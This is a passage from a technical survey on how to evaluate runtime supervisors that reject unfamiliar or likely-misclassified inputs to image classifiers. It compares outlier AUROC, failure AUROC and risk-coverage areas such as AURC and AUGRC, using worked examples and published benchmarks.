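Here $w$ is the share of failures that are outliers (5 out of 8 in the example). The formula again assumes that the network is wrong on every outlier.

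| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| $P(O > C)$ | 57/60 = 0.950 | 50/60 = 0.833 |
| $P(O > W)$ | 8/15 = 0.533 | 15/15 = 1.000 |
| $P(W > C)$ | 36/36 = 1.000 | 9/36 = 0.250 |
| Outlier AUROC | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.969 | 0.615 |

A is better than B at telling outliers from correct inliers. B exactly offsets this by ranking every outlier above every wrong inlier, which does nothing for safety because both should be rejected. B is also worse than chance at ranking wrong inliers above correct ones ($P(W > C) < 0.5$), which is the comparison that matters for catching the network's own mistakes.

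If the outliers keep their ranks, the three wrong inliers can be placed among the fifteen inlier positions in 455 ways. Every placement gives the same two detection curves, but the failure AUROC ranges from 0.521 to 0.969, with an average of 0.729. A has the highest value.

Tuning a supervisor for outlier AUROC can therefore do harm. Suppose an engineer changed A to give the three misclassified inliers the lowest scores and kept the other inputs in the same order. The outlier AUROC would rise from 0.867 to 0.96, but the failure AUROC would fall from 0.969 to 0.594, and CBPL would drop from 75% to zero.

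The second term also puts softmax supervisors at a disadvantage. Krumpl and colleagues found that softmax separates outliers from correctly classified inliers much better than from misclassified ones. The usual outlier AUROC combines the two comparisons, so softmax gets a lower AUROC for assigning low confidence to inlier images that the network misclassified.

### Two different ideal scores

Even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the world, the best score for finding outliers would differ from the best score for finding failures. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman et al., 2026) sets out the ideal score for each task. For outliers, it is the ratio $p_\text{out}(x)/p_\text{in}(x)$, which measures how much more often an input like $x$ occurs among outliers than among inliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more outliers at any given false positive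 rate. This ratio doesn't depend on the network or on how serious its errors are. For failures, where the aim is to minimise the risk on accepted inputs, the ideal score is the expected loss of the network's output on $x$.

The two can be put in one formula. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is an outlier, which rises with the ratio above, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the network is wrong on $x$ if it is an inlier. If the network is wrong on every outlier, then

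$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = q(x) + (1 - q(x))\,e(x)$$

If $e(x)$ is the same for every input, both ideal scores put the inputs in the same order, so the distinction is harmless. In practice, $e(x)$ varies because some inliers are much harder for a network than others. When outliers are rare, $q(x)$ is close to zero for most inputs, so $e(x)$ determines almost the whole order.

Paplhám and colleagues also compared fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty on image datasets where each image had labels from several people, which show how ambiguous it is. One task was to find the inputs on which a network does worse than the best possible predictor. Some methods near the top of the ranking for one task were near the bottom for another. The rankings within each task were stable across random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between tasks.

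### One outlier in a hundred

A quarter of the inputs in the example are outliers, probably a far larger share than most networks receive in use. If the scores within each group stay the same, reweighting the groups gives the effect of rarer outliers, as it does for precision.

Suppose both supervisors accept the inputs at ranks 1 to 13. Each then accepts 80% of inliers and 20% of outliers. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers and 9,900 inliers, and the network misclassifies 1,980 of the inliers. Without a supervisor, it fails on those 1,980 inliers and all 100 outliers, a risk of 20.8%.

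Each supervisor accepts 7,940 of these inputs. The only failures A accepts are 20 outliers, so the risk falls to 0.25%. B accepts the same 20 outliers and all 1,980 wrong inliers, so the risk rises to 25.2%.

B hasn't caused any new errors. It has blocked 80 outliers but also sent 1,980 correct answers to the fallback, so the network's mistakes make up a larger share of the answers that remain. How serious this is depends on the fallback, but a passenger who trusts whatever the supervisor lets through is worse off with B than without it.

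| Prevalence of outliers | Risk without a supervisor | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.0% | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| 8.3% | 26.7% | 2.2% | 26.7% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 0.25% | 25.2% |

At this threshold, B leaves the risk unchanged if one input in twelve is an outlier. A test with 25% outliers would therefore show B reducing the risk, even though B would increase it on a road where outliers are rare.

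A's 0.25% is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on A rejecting every wrong inlier, and there were only three. At 95% confidence, rejecting three out of three is compatible with a supervisor that rejects as few as 37% of wrong inliers in the long run.

The outlier AUROC stays at 0.867 for both supervisors at every prevalence. The failure AUROC doesn't, because outliers make up a smaller share $w$ of the failures when they are rare:

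$$w = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

At 1% prevalence $w$ is 4.8%. A's failure AUROC rises to 0.998, and B's falls to 0.278, well below chance.

A change in prevalence can also reverse the ranking of two supervisors. Suppose one has $P(O > C) = 0.99$ and $P(W > C) = 0.65$, and the other has 0.85 for both. The first has the higher failure AUROC in the example's mix, 0.863 against 0.850, but the lower one at 1% prevalence, 0.666 against 0.850. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) studies this problem for any mixture of groups, such as types and severities of image corruption. Leading within every group doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC on the mixture, because the AUROC also counts pairs drawn from two different groups.

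Papers could avoid much of this trouble by reporting $P(O > C)$ and $P(W > C)$ separately, along with the network's accuracy. Neither probability depends on the prevalence, so readers could calculate the failure AUROC at their own prevalence.

### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

B is a bad supervisor, but even a perfect outlier detector would miss some of the network's failures. In the example, it would reject the five outliers and accept all fifteen inliers, including the three that the network gets wrong. It would therefore miss three of the eight failures, and the accepted inputs would have a risk of 20%.

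*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, tests this idea on real networks. It defines a network's scope as the inputs the network gets right, and calls the detection of failures out-of-model-scope detection. The experiments paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine sets of outliers, for 27 pairs in total. Of each nine sets, three contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images made brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained images altered to fool the network. Testing each pair with two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 test cases.

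Guérin and colleagues used the test labels to simulate a perfect outlier detector, which rejects exactly the images labelled as outliers. In the 18 cases with new classes, the median share of the network's errors that it caught was below 93%. On the altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions. For example, a ResNet-34 still labelled 55% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at the brightness used in the experiment, and a perfect outlier detector would reject all of them.

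The 7% miss rate is, if anything, too optimistic. On new classes, a perfect outlier detector catches a share $w$ of the network's errors, and $w$ depends on how many outliers the tester included. If the network is 92.5% accurate on inliers, the detector misses 7% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of inliers and outliers, but 88% when outliers make up only 1% of the test.

The second experiment asked whether outlier tests at least pick the right supervisor. It compared six:

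- the maximum softmax probability;
- the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number;
- both of these again with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations first;
- the Mahalanobis distance;
- Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training data in the network's feature space and rejects anything outside them.

A statistical test compared each pair of supervisors across the 54 cases to check whether one was reliably better. The results depended on whether the target was failures or outliers. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of failures but did not stand out in the same way for outliers, and the benefit of ReAct was clearest for failures.

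In these comparisons, every supervisor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, ran at the threshold that gave it the best balance of precision and recall on the test. An engineer can't choose a threshold that way before deployment, so the rankings show each supervisor at its best.

Choosing failures as the target also changes how to build a supervisor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers in feature space that enlarged the boxes of Outside-the-Box. Leaving them out when fitting the boxes raised the average share of failures caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across the test cases, and the change adds no computation at run time.

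### Softmax against the specialists

Much research on supervisors aims to catch a network's errors but measures something else. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, identifies three pitfalls.

Separate research communities test their methods with separate measures, so methods with the same purpose are never compared. The failure AUROC can also mislead when a method changes how the network trains, because this changes which errors there are to find. A method that made the network worse by adding easily spotted errors could improve its own failure AUROC. ConfidNet, for example, trains an extra part of the network to predict whether an answer is right. It had beaten a softmax score averaged over dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off. But dropout also made the network more accurate. When Jaeger and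 colleagues averaged the risk over all coverages, a measure that includes the network's own accuracy, dropout had a slightly lower risk on CIFAR-100, at 6.7% against 7.3%. The comparison of A and B avoids this problem because both supervise the same network.

Another pitfall is testing on too few sources of failure. Outlier researchers test almost only on new classes, while researchers who study misclassification test almost only on familiar data. Both groups therefore mostly leave out blurry pictures, images from a different hospital's scanner and unfamiliar breeds of a familiar animal. The remaining pitfall, which separates A from B, is testing how well a detector identifies outliers when the stated purpose is to catch errors.

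The study then put methods from all these communities into one benchmark, FD-Shifts. Its six groups of tests use tissue slides, wildlife camera photographs, the CIFAR datasets and other images. Some test images are ordinary, some show new sub-types of known classes or entirely new classes, and some are corrupted in one of 15 ways at one of five strengths. The supervised networks were a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

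No specialised method beat softmax across the whole range. Either the plain softmax score or its dropout version was best or close to best on all ordinary test sets and on every kind of shift except new classes. The results for the transformer on CIFAR-100 show the pattern, again as risk averaged over all coverages:

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
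| New sub-types of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis was ahead on two of the three sets of new classes and behind everywhere else. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that outlier methods help mainly when the new classes are very different from the old ones. That seems a little too simple given this table, where Mahalanobis leads on CIFAR-10, whose images are similar to the old classes, and trails on house numbers.

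Other scores may have beaten softmax in some earlier comparisons because its outputs were rounded to exactly 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this affected 82% of the transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the softmax score's failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. This rounding is worth checking for before using softmax as a baseline for a very confident network.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

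The finding has held up well for errors on known classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used the FD-Shifts protocol to compare 22 scores and grouped those statistically tied for first place. Softmax-type scores performed best at detecting misclassified inliers, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Other families performed best on new classes, and the best family depended on the network and on how different the new classes were.

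A small experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which used only familiar images, points the same way. For a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% accuracy, the failure AUROC was 0.923 for softmax and 0.822 for the distance to the average features of the predicted class. Adding this distance to a combination of softmax and entropy, a related measure, lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. These results come from one network, trained once, and a deliberately simple distance.

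Shin and Kim (2026) provide much broader evidence in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They tested 19 existing scores on five ImageNet networks, using corrupted photographs, photographs selected because networks find them hard to classify, and drawings or sculptures. All the images show classes the networks were trained on, so every failure is a misclassification. On one transformer, ViT-B/16, the average failure AUROC was 0.854 for softmax and 0.423 for Mahalanobis. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Mahalanobis tended to rate the network's errors as more normal than its correct answers, as B does. Mahalanobis reached 0.807 on another network, ConvNeXt-B, so its performance depends on the network.

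Shin and Kim think that most feature-based scores measure how well an image fits the known classes, which softmax already captures. Their method, CANARY, measures how unusual an image is for its predicted class along the directions in feature space where the training data vary least. Like most methods that beat softmax, it does so in combination with softmax. The combination matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests on their main risk-coverage measure, but the gains were small. The average failure AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where softmax was weakest.

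Softmax compares less favourably when tests contain both misclassified inliers and outliers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counted both as failures. For a CIFAR-100 network with outliers similar to the training data, softmax had an average risk of 20.3%, against 21.4% for ReAct and 34.0% for Mahalanobis. With very different outliers, ReAct had a lower risk than softmax (33.6% against 36.8%), and Mahalanobis again had the highest of the three, at 46.5%.

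Li, Sha and colleagues also found a real case where outlier detection improved while error detection got worse. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100 twice, once normally and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% and improved the outlier AUROC on handwritten digits, but the risk-coverage result on familiar images got worse. Since the network made slightly fewer mistakes, softmax must have become worse at ranking them. A team that looked only at accuracy and outlier AUROC would have chosen CutMix.

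### Leaving out the wrong inliers

Anyone testing a supervisor on new classes has to decide how to treat inliers that the network misclassifies. Traditional outlier tests treat them as negatives, which rewards the supervisor for accepting mistakes. If they are treated as failures instead, the result depends partly on ordinary misclassifications, which may outweigh the new classes that the test is meant to cover.

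As a compromise, Jaeger and colleagues propose removing misclassified inliers from this test and comparing outliers only with correct inliers. In the pair notation, that leaves $P(O > C)$. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier adopted the same rule so that flagging ordinary errors would not improve a score's result, and they tested misclassification separately on the inliers.

The compromise only partly works for A and B. It correctly puts A ahead, with an AUROC of 0.95 against B's 0.833, but it removes from the test the wrong inliers that make B dangerous. When the inputs at ranks 1 to 13 are accepted, B is left with nine correct inliers and one outlier, a risk of 10% instead of the actual 31%. A's risk is 7.7% either way, so the gap between the two supervisors shrinks from about 23 percentage points to about 2.

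Removing misclassified images also gives each network a different test set, since the networks make different mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues accept this because a less accurate network loses more inliers, which makes outliers a larger share of its test set and worsens its average risk. This penalty for misclassification is indirect and depends on how many outliers the tester included.

The compromise is reasonable for finding which score recognises new classes. It can't show how often the guarded network will be wrong, and a second test on the inliers only partly fixes this. Because the supervisor uses a single threshold, the two tests have to be combined at that threshold and at a realistic prevalence.

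### The case for detecting outliers anyway

Guérin and colleagues argue that supervisors should always be judged by the errors they catch, since testers have labelled data and can easily compute which outputs are wrong. This argument is hard to dispute for image classifiers with good labels, but it doesn't fit several other situations.

Some anomaly detectors have no network to supervise. Jaeger and colleagues exempt these cases, in which nobody has defined a classification task and the data may have no labels. For example, a camera that checks a production line for anything odd succeeds when it finds something odd.

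In other cases the two targets coincide, because an input from a class the network doesn't know is both an outlier and a failure. These may also be the errors that supervisors based on the network's own uncertainty are least able to catch. When Li and colleagues tested a network on images of dogs, a class left out of its training, even the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. A test dominated by ordinary misclassifications could hide such a weakness.

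Labels can be a problem even when there is a network. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a car's steering angle. Its output is always off by some amount, so a tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and a different choice could change which supervisor looks best. Outlier labels also involve arbitrary choices, but a tester can label a snowy road as an outlier without knowing the right steering angle for it.

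Perhaps the best argument for rejecting unfamiliar inputs is that they undermine the evidence for the network's safety, even when its answers are right. Gogulapati, for instance, used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold with a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, of at most 5% error among accepted inputs. The network then accepted 85% of the test images, with an observed error of about 2%. The guarantee no longer holds in fog, even if the network answers correctly. An engineer who wants to stay within the tested conditions therefore has good reason to reject foggy images, although a test based on failures would count many of those rejections as mistakes.

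According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is among the authorities that stress the need for outlier monitoring. The paper proposes using three monitors together. One checks that the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, another checks for inputs within those conditions that are unlike the training data, and a third checks for likely errors of the particular network. The paper treats an outlier as a threat, meaning an input that could cause a failure but may not.

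EASA's guidance also separates monitoring of the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains why monitoring only the input and output may not be enough. An image can look ordinary and produce a confident answer even though the internal features that the network normally relies on are missing, so neither the input nor the output shows that anything is wrong.

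These arguments justify having an outlier detector, and the outlier AUROC is a fair measure of how well it detects outliers, but they don't justify using the AUROC as evidence that the network makes fewer mistakes. To check that, a tester has to record which inliers the network gets wrong and where the supervisor ranks them.

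## Summarising a risk-coverage curve in one number

A risk-coverage curve uses a supervisor's ranking of the network's failures to give the risk at every threshold. Two curves can cross, and anyone comparing a dozen supervisors will want one number for each. Researchers usually take an area under the curve, but they disagree about which area, mainly because they disagree about how much a single error on a highly trusted input should count.

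### AURC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, used it to evaluate confidence scores, and it became the most common summary of the curve. If $R_k$ is the selective risk when the supervisor accepts the $k$ least anomalous of $n$ inputs, then

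$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

In the twenty-input example, A's risk is zero for the first nine values of $k$, 10% at $k=10$ and 40% at $k=20$. The average of all twenty values is 0.117 for A and 0.334 for B. A lower average is better, and a random order would average 0.4, the network's error rate on all the inputs. The average risks in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison of softmax with Mahalanobis were AURC values.

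Errors contribute very unequally to this average. An error at rank $j$ is among the accepted inputs whenever $k \ge j$, and it then adds $1/k$ to the selective risk. Its total contribution is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

With twenty inputs, an error at rank 1 adds 0.180 to the area under the risk-coverage curve, one at rank 10 adds 0.038 and one at rank 20 adds 0.0025. B's wrong inlier at rank 2 adds 0.130, more than A's eight failures combined.

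The imbalance grows with the size of the test. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that with unlimited data, AURC is the error rate with each error multiplied by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs that the supervisor trusts no more than the input that caused the error. These weights average 1 but have no upper limit. In a test with 10,000 images, a failure on the most trusted image counts as much as 14 failures in the middle of the ranking.

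Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where, of two scores, the one with lower accuracy and poorer ranking of failures had the better AURC. One of the curves had four sharp peaks at low coverage, each caused by a single high-confidence failure out of 446 failures in total. The failures with the highest confidence were mostly ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC may partly measure label errors.

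### E-AURC and the normalised version

Even a perfect supervisor has an AURC above zero, because it has to start accepting failures once it has accepted every correct answer. In the example, the best order puts the eight failures at ranks 13 to 20 and gives an AURC of 0.103. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, or E-AURC:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*, \qquad \text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

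Here $r$ is the network's error rate on all inputs. E-AURC is 0.014 for A and 0.230 for B. (The approximation is meant for large tests. For twenty inputs it gives a minimum of 0.094.)

The subtraction removes only part of the effect of the network's accuracy, although it was meant to isolate the quality of the ranking. A perfect ranking scores zero for every network, but the score of a random ranking still depends on accuracy. Its expected AURC is the network's error rate $r$, so its E-AURC is about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. That is 0.049 for a network with 5% errors and 0.31 for one with 40% errors, although the supervisor is equally useless in both cases.

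Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC (NAURC) corrects this by dividing E-AURC by $r - \text{AURC}^*$. A perfect order then scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average, whatever the network's accuracy. A gets 0.05 and B gets 0.78. But as Traub and colleagues point out, NAURC is only a shifted and rescaled AURC for any one network. A few highly trusted errors therefore still dominate it.

### AUGRC

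Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that summarises all thresholds:

- It reflects both the network's accuracy and the supervisor's ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It measures ranking quality by how far the order is from the ideal one, as AUROC does by counting pairs.
- It works with any score, including one from a detector that ignores the network's output.
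- It works with any measure of error, such as one that gives rare classes more weight.

The failure AUROC does not measure accuracy. The Brier score compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, so it can't evaluate an autoencoder, whose score is not a probability. AURC can improve even when accuracy and ranking both get worse.

Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which averages accepted failures as a share of all inputs. An accepted error now adds $1/n$ at every coverage, however few other inputs the supervisor accepts. With straight lines between the points of the curve, an error at rank $j$ contributes

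$$\frac{n - j + \tfrac12}{n^2}$$

A failure's weight falls in equal steps from one rank to the next. In a test with 10,000 images, a failure on the most trusted image counts as much as two failures in the middle of the ranking, instead of 14.

The eight contributions add up to $35/400 = 0.0875$ for A and $69/400 = 0.1725$ for B. Some software takes a plain average over the ranks instead, which gives 0.0975 and 0.1825. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that the plain average is higher by the error rate divided by $2n$. This difference is the same for two supervisors of one network, but it can change a comparison between two networks in a small test.

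AUGRC also has a simple meaning. Draw two inputs at random and set the threshold at the score of one of them. AUGRC is the probability that the other input is a failure and that the supervisor accepts it. (Flach and colleagues imagined the same way of choosing thresholds when they defended AUROC.) Either the input that sets the threshold is one the network got right, and the failure ranks as more trusted, or both inputs are failures, in which case the order is a coin toss. Adding the two probabilities gives

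$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot acc\,(1-acc) + \tfrac12(1-acc)^2$$

where $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the failure AUROC and $acc$ is the share of all test inputs that the network handles correctly. In the example $acc$ is 60%, since every outlier counts as a failure. Using the 80% accuracy on inliers would give the wrong answer. With failure AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.615, the formula returns 0.0875 and 0.1725, as before.

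The second term, 0.08 here, is what a perfect ranking would score. A is therefore within 0.0075 of the best possible result.

Two supervisors of the same network share the same $acc$, so the formula means that AUGRC must rank them in the same order as the failure AUROC. AUGRC therefore adds information only when the networks differ. For this reason, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, chose not to use AUGRC as an independent check, after confirming the formula on its own results to within 0.00001.

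### When the measures disagree

Suppose two networks, P and Q, each receive twenty inputs and each have their own supervisor.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the failures | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.106 |
| E-AURC | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| NAURC | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.081 |

P is more accurate and has a slightly better ranking, but Q scores better on the first three areas because of P's one failure at rank 1. By NAURC, P's supervisor appears barely better than chance. Traub and colleagues used a similar example with twenty predictions to argue against AURC.

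They then re-ranked 13 confidence scores on the FD-Shifts benchmark. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. They resampled each test set 500 times and found both rankings stable, so random variation in the test images doesn't explain the changes. On CIFAR-10, one learned score moved from eighth place to third. The practical difference may be small, though, since AUGRC on that dataset ranged only from 0.0041 for the best of the 13 scores to 0.0056 for the worst.

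Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested detectors of malicious Android apps over 30 months and kept E-AURC, rather than AUGRC, as their main measure of ranking. They chose it because they care most about low coverage, where a confident error gets through without any review, and AUGRC gives that region less weight. The two measures ranked their methods in nearly the same order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means the same order). Because E-AURC still depends on the error rate, they also read it alongside a measure of detection performance.

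Their reason doesn't quite fit their own deployment simulation, where they aim to send about 12% of apps to analysts. The detector would then run at about 88% coverage, which isn't low.

The same disagreement occurs in research on training. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use the AURC weights to reward language models. They think it is sensible to weight confident answers heavily, because those answers stay accepted longest as the threshold gets stricter. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, object that the order among very confident examples usually means little, and their training method concentrates on the uncertain ones.

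For P and Q, which side is right depends on the coverage. At 50% coverage, P is wrong on 10% of accepted inputs and Q on none. The curves meet at 60%, and at 80% coverage P is wrong on 6% and Q on 31%. Q, which has the lower AURC, is the better choice for an engineer who plans to accept only the safest half of the inputs, and P is better for one who plans to accept most of them.

The area under a risk-coverage curve can't show which method is best at a particular coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a case in which a method had a good area because it was best at coverages of 50% to 70%, but did worse at 80%, the coverage used for the comparison. For a supervisor about to be deployed, the risk at the intended coverage matters more than any of these areas. AUGRC seems the better default for a benchmark with no particular use in mind, since one wrong label can't change it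 much.

### Errors with different costs

All the measures so far treat every failure as equally bad. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *UtilityBench* that no measure built only on the sequence of right and wrong answers can reflect that some errors do more harm than others. To see why, suppose a network overlooks a pedestrian on one input and mistakes a van for a lorry on another, and the supervisor ranks these errors 10th and 20th. Swapping the two errors leaves the sequence unchanged, and therefore also AURC, E-AURC and the failure AUROC. But the total harm over all thresholds is greater when the supervisor ranks the missed pedestrian as more trustworthy than the misidentified van.

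AUGRC has the same limitation when it counts errors as 0 or 1. Its definition also allows a different loss for each error, which would distinguish the two orders, but someone has to assign those losses. Lei and colleagues did so for 15,000 language-model questions by having other models judge which mistakes would be worst. On a sample of 1,500, the models' judgments had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of 25 people.

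Multiplying each error by its cost still leaves out the value of correct answers. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1 with one that has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. The expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so a cost-weighted AURC would be lower if the first answer, which is probably wrong, were accepted first. The same is true of a cost-weighted AUGRC, which also counts only losses. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected values are 0.01 and 0.80, and the second answer should be accepted first.

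### Ties and small samples

When several inputs have the same score, the scores don't determine the order that the formulas require. If a supervisor gave all twenty inputs in the example the same score, AURC could be anything from 0.103 to 0.752, depending on their order in the data file. Herzog and colleagues, Lei and colleagues and Gogulapati all avoid this by averaging over every possible order within a tied group. In practice, each tied input gets the mean weight of the ranks its group occupies. The useless supervisor then gets an AURC of 0.4, as it should.

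Ties matter most when softmax outputs round to exactly 1, because the tied inputs are then the most trusted ones, which have the largest weights in AURC. The averaged curve also includes coverages that no threshold can reach, since a threshold accepts either the whole tied group or none of it.

Estimates of AURC from small samples are slightly biased, because the true weight of an error depends on its rank in the whole population, which a sample can only approximate. Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that the error of the usual estimate shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$, a little more slowly than for an ordinary average. They also compared batches of 8 to 1,024 test examples with the full test sets. The usual estimate approached the full-set value as the batches grew, but SELE, a simpler approximation that other researchers had designed for training, stayed too low.

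Studies that split their data into several folds and train a new network for each can either pool the predictions to compute one AURC or average the AURC over the folds. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that the two results can be quite different. Confidence scores are rescaled differently in each fold, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in two folds. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids the problem by computing AURC and AUGRC separately in each fold of 1,000 images.

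Choosing between supervisors by AUGRC also takes more labelled data than choosing between networks by accuracy. An input on which two networks agree can't affect which is more accurate, so it needs no label. Two supervisors of one network share every answer and differ only in their rankings, so any label might decide the comparison. Kuboyama found that, with pretrained image classifiers and 10,000 test images, identifying the best confidence score with certainty required between 68% and 91% of the labels. Accepting any score with an AUGRC within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

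### The share of outliers moves every area

If every outlier counts as a failure, adding outliers to a test set raises the error rate $r$, and all these areas depend on $r$. The table changes only the share of outliers in the twenty-input example, keeping the scores within each group fixed. The AURC and E-AURC values are calculated assuming a large test set.

| Share of outliers | $r$ | AUGRC, A | AUGRC, B | Lowest possible AUGRC | Lowest possible AURC | E-AURC of a random order |
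|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 0.022 | 0.141 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.190 | 0.243 | 0.180 | 0.233 | 0.37 |

A's 0.190 in a test with 50% outliers is close to the minimum for that test. B's 0.141 in a test with 1% outliers is worse than the 0.104 that a random order would get, even though it is lower than A's value. In every row, NAURC is 0 for the best possible order and 1 for a random order, but values in between still change with the proportion of outliers because the mix of outliers and misclassified inliers among the failures changes.

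In Traub and colleagues' benchmark, softmax on CIFAR-10 had an AUGRC of 0.005 on ordinary test images and between 0.154 and 0.291 once the test included outliers. If half the inputs are outliers and the network fails on all of them, even a perfect supervisor can't get below 0.125, so most of the increase would come from the make-up of the test.

A reader can recalculate AUGRC for a different share of outliers if the paper reports the network's accuracy on inliers and the two pair probabilities, $P(O > C)$ and $P(W > C)$. These three numbers give the failure AUROC at any share of outliers, and the formula then gives AUGRC. Recalculating AURC requires the full ranking, which papers rarely publish.

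## Separate scores for unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes

AURC and AUGRC both evaluate a single ranking, which has to put both outliers and wrong inliers near the top to do well. A distance to the training data may pick out the outliers, but it gives little information about which familiar images the network is likely to misclassify. A softmax score gives that information, but it can be low for a picture of something absent from the training data. Several research groups have therefore tried combining two scores, one for each kind of input.

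### What single scores miss

Xia and Bouganis measured both abilities for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The network misclassified 19% of its inliers. The table gives $P(O > C)$, averaged over nine sets of outliers, and $P(W > C)$.

| Score | Outliers above correct inliers | Wrong inliers above correct inliers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Energy | 92.1% | 82.1% |
| ViM | 92.3% | 80.6% |
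| Feature norm | 78.2% | 48.1% |
| Residual | 58.5% | 47.6% |

The feature norm is the sum of the absolute values of the network's features. The residual is the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the directions in which the training data vary most. ViM adds this residual to the energy score. Neither the norm nor the residual uses the layer that chooses between classes, so it isn't surprising that both are slightly worse than chance at finding mistakes. Energy and ViM score about one percentage point higher than softmax at detecting outliers, but eight to ten points lower at detecting misclassified inliers.

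Softmax can also fail completely to distinguish inputs from unknown classes. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) describes inputs for which all the known classes are equally likely. With ten known classes, an ideal softmax gives each of them 10%, whether the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class is 1% or 99%. Any threshold then accepts all of these inputs or none of them.

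### The optimal rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best supervisor would do if it knew the distributions of inliers and outliers exactly. Their simplest model assigns a cost to each outcome. Suppose a wrong answer on an inlier costs 1, rejecting an inlier costs $c_1$, accepting an outlier costs $c_2$ and rejecting an outlier costs $c_3$. As before, $\pi$ is the prevalence of outliers and $e(x)$ is the probability that the network is wrong on $x$ if $x$ is an inlier. Accepting $x$ is cheaper than rejecting it when

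$$(1-\pi)\,p_\text{in}(x)\,e(x) + \pi\,p_\text{out}(x)\,c_2 \;<\; (1-\pi)\,p_\text{in}(x)\,c_1 + \pi\,p_\text{out}(x)\,c_3$$

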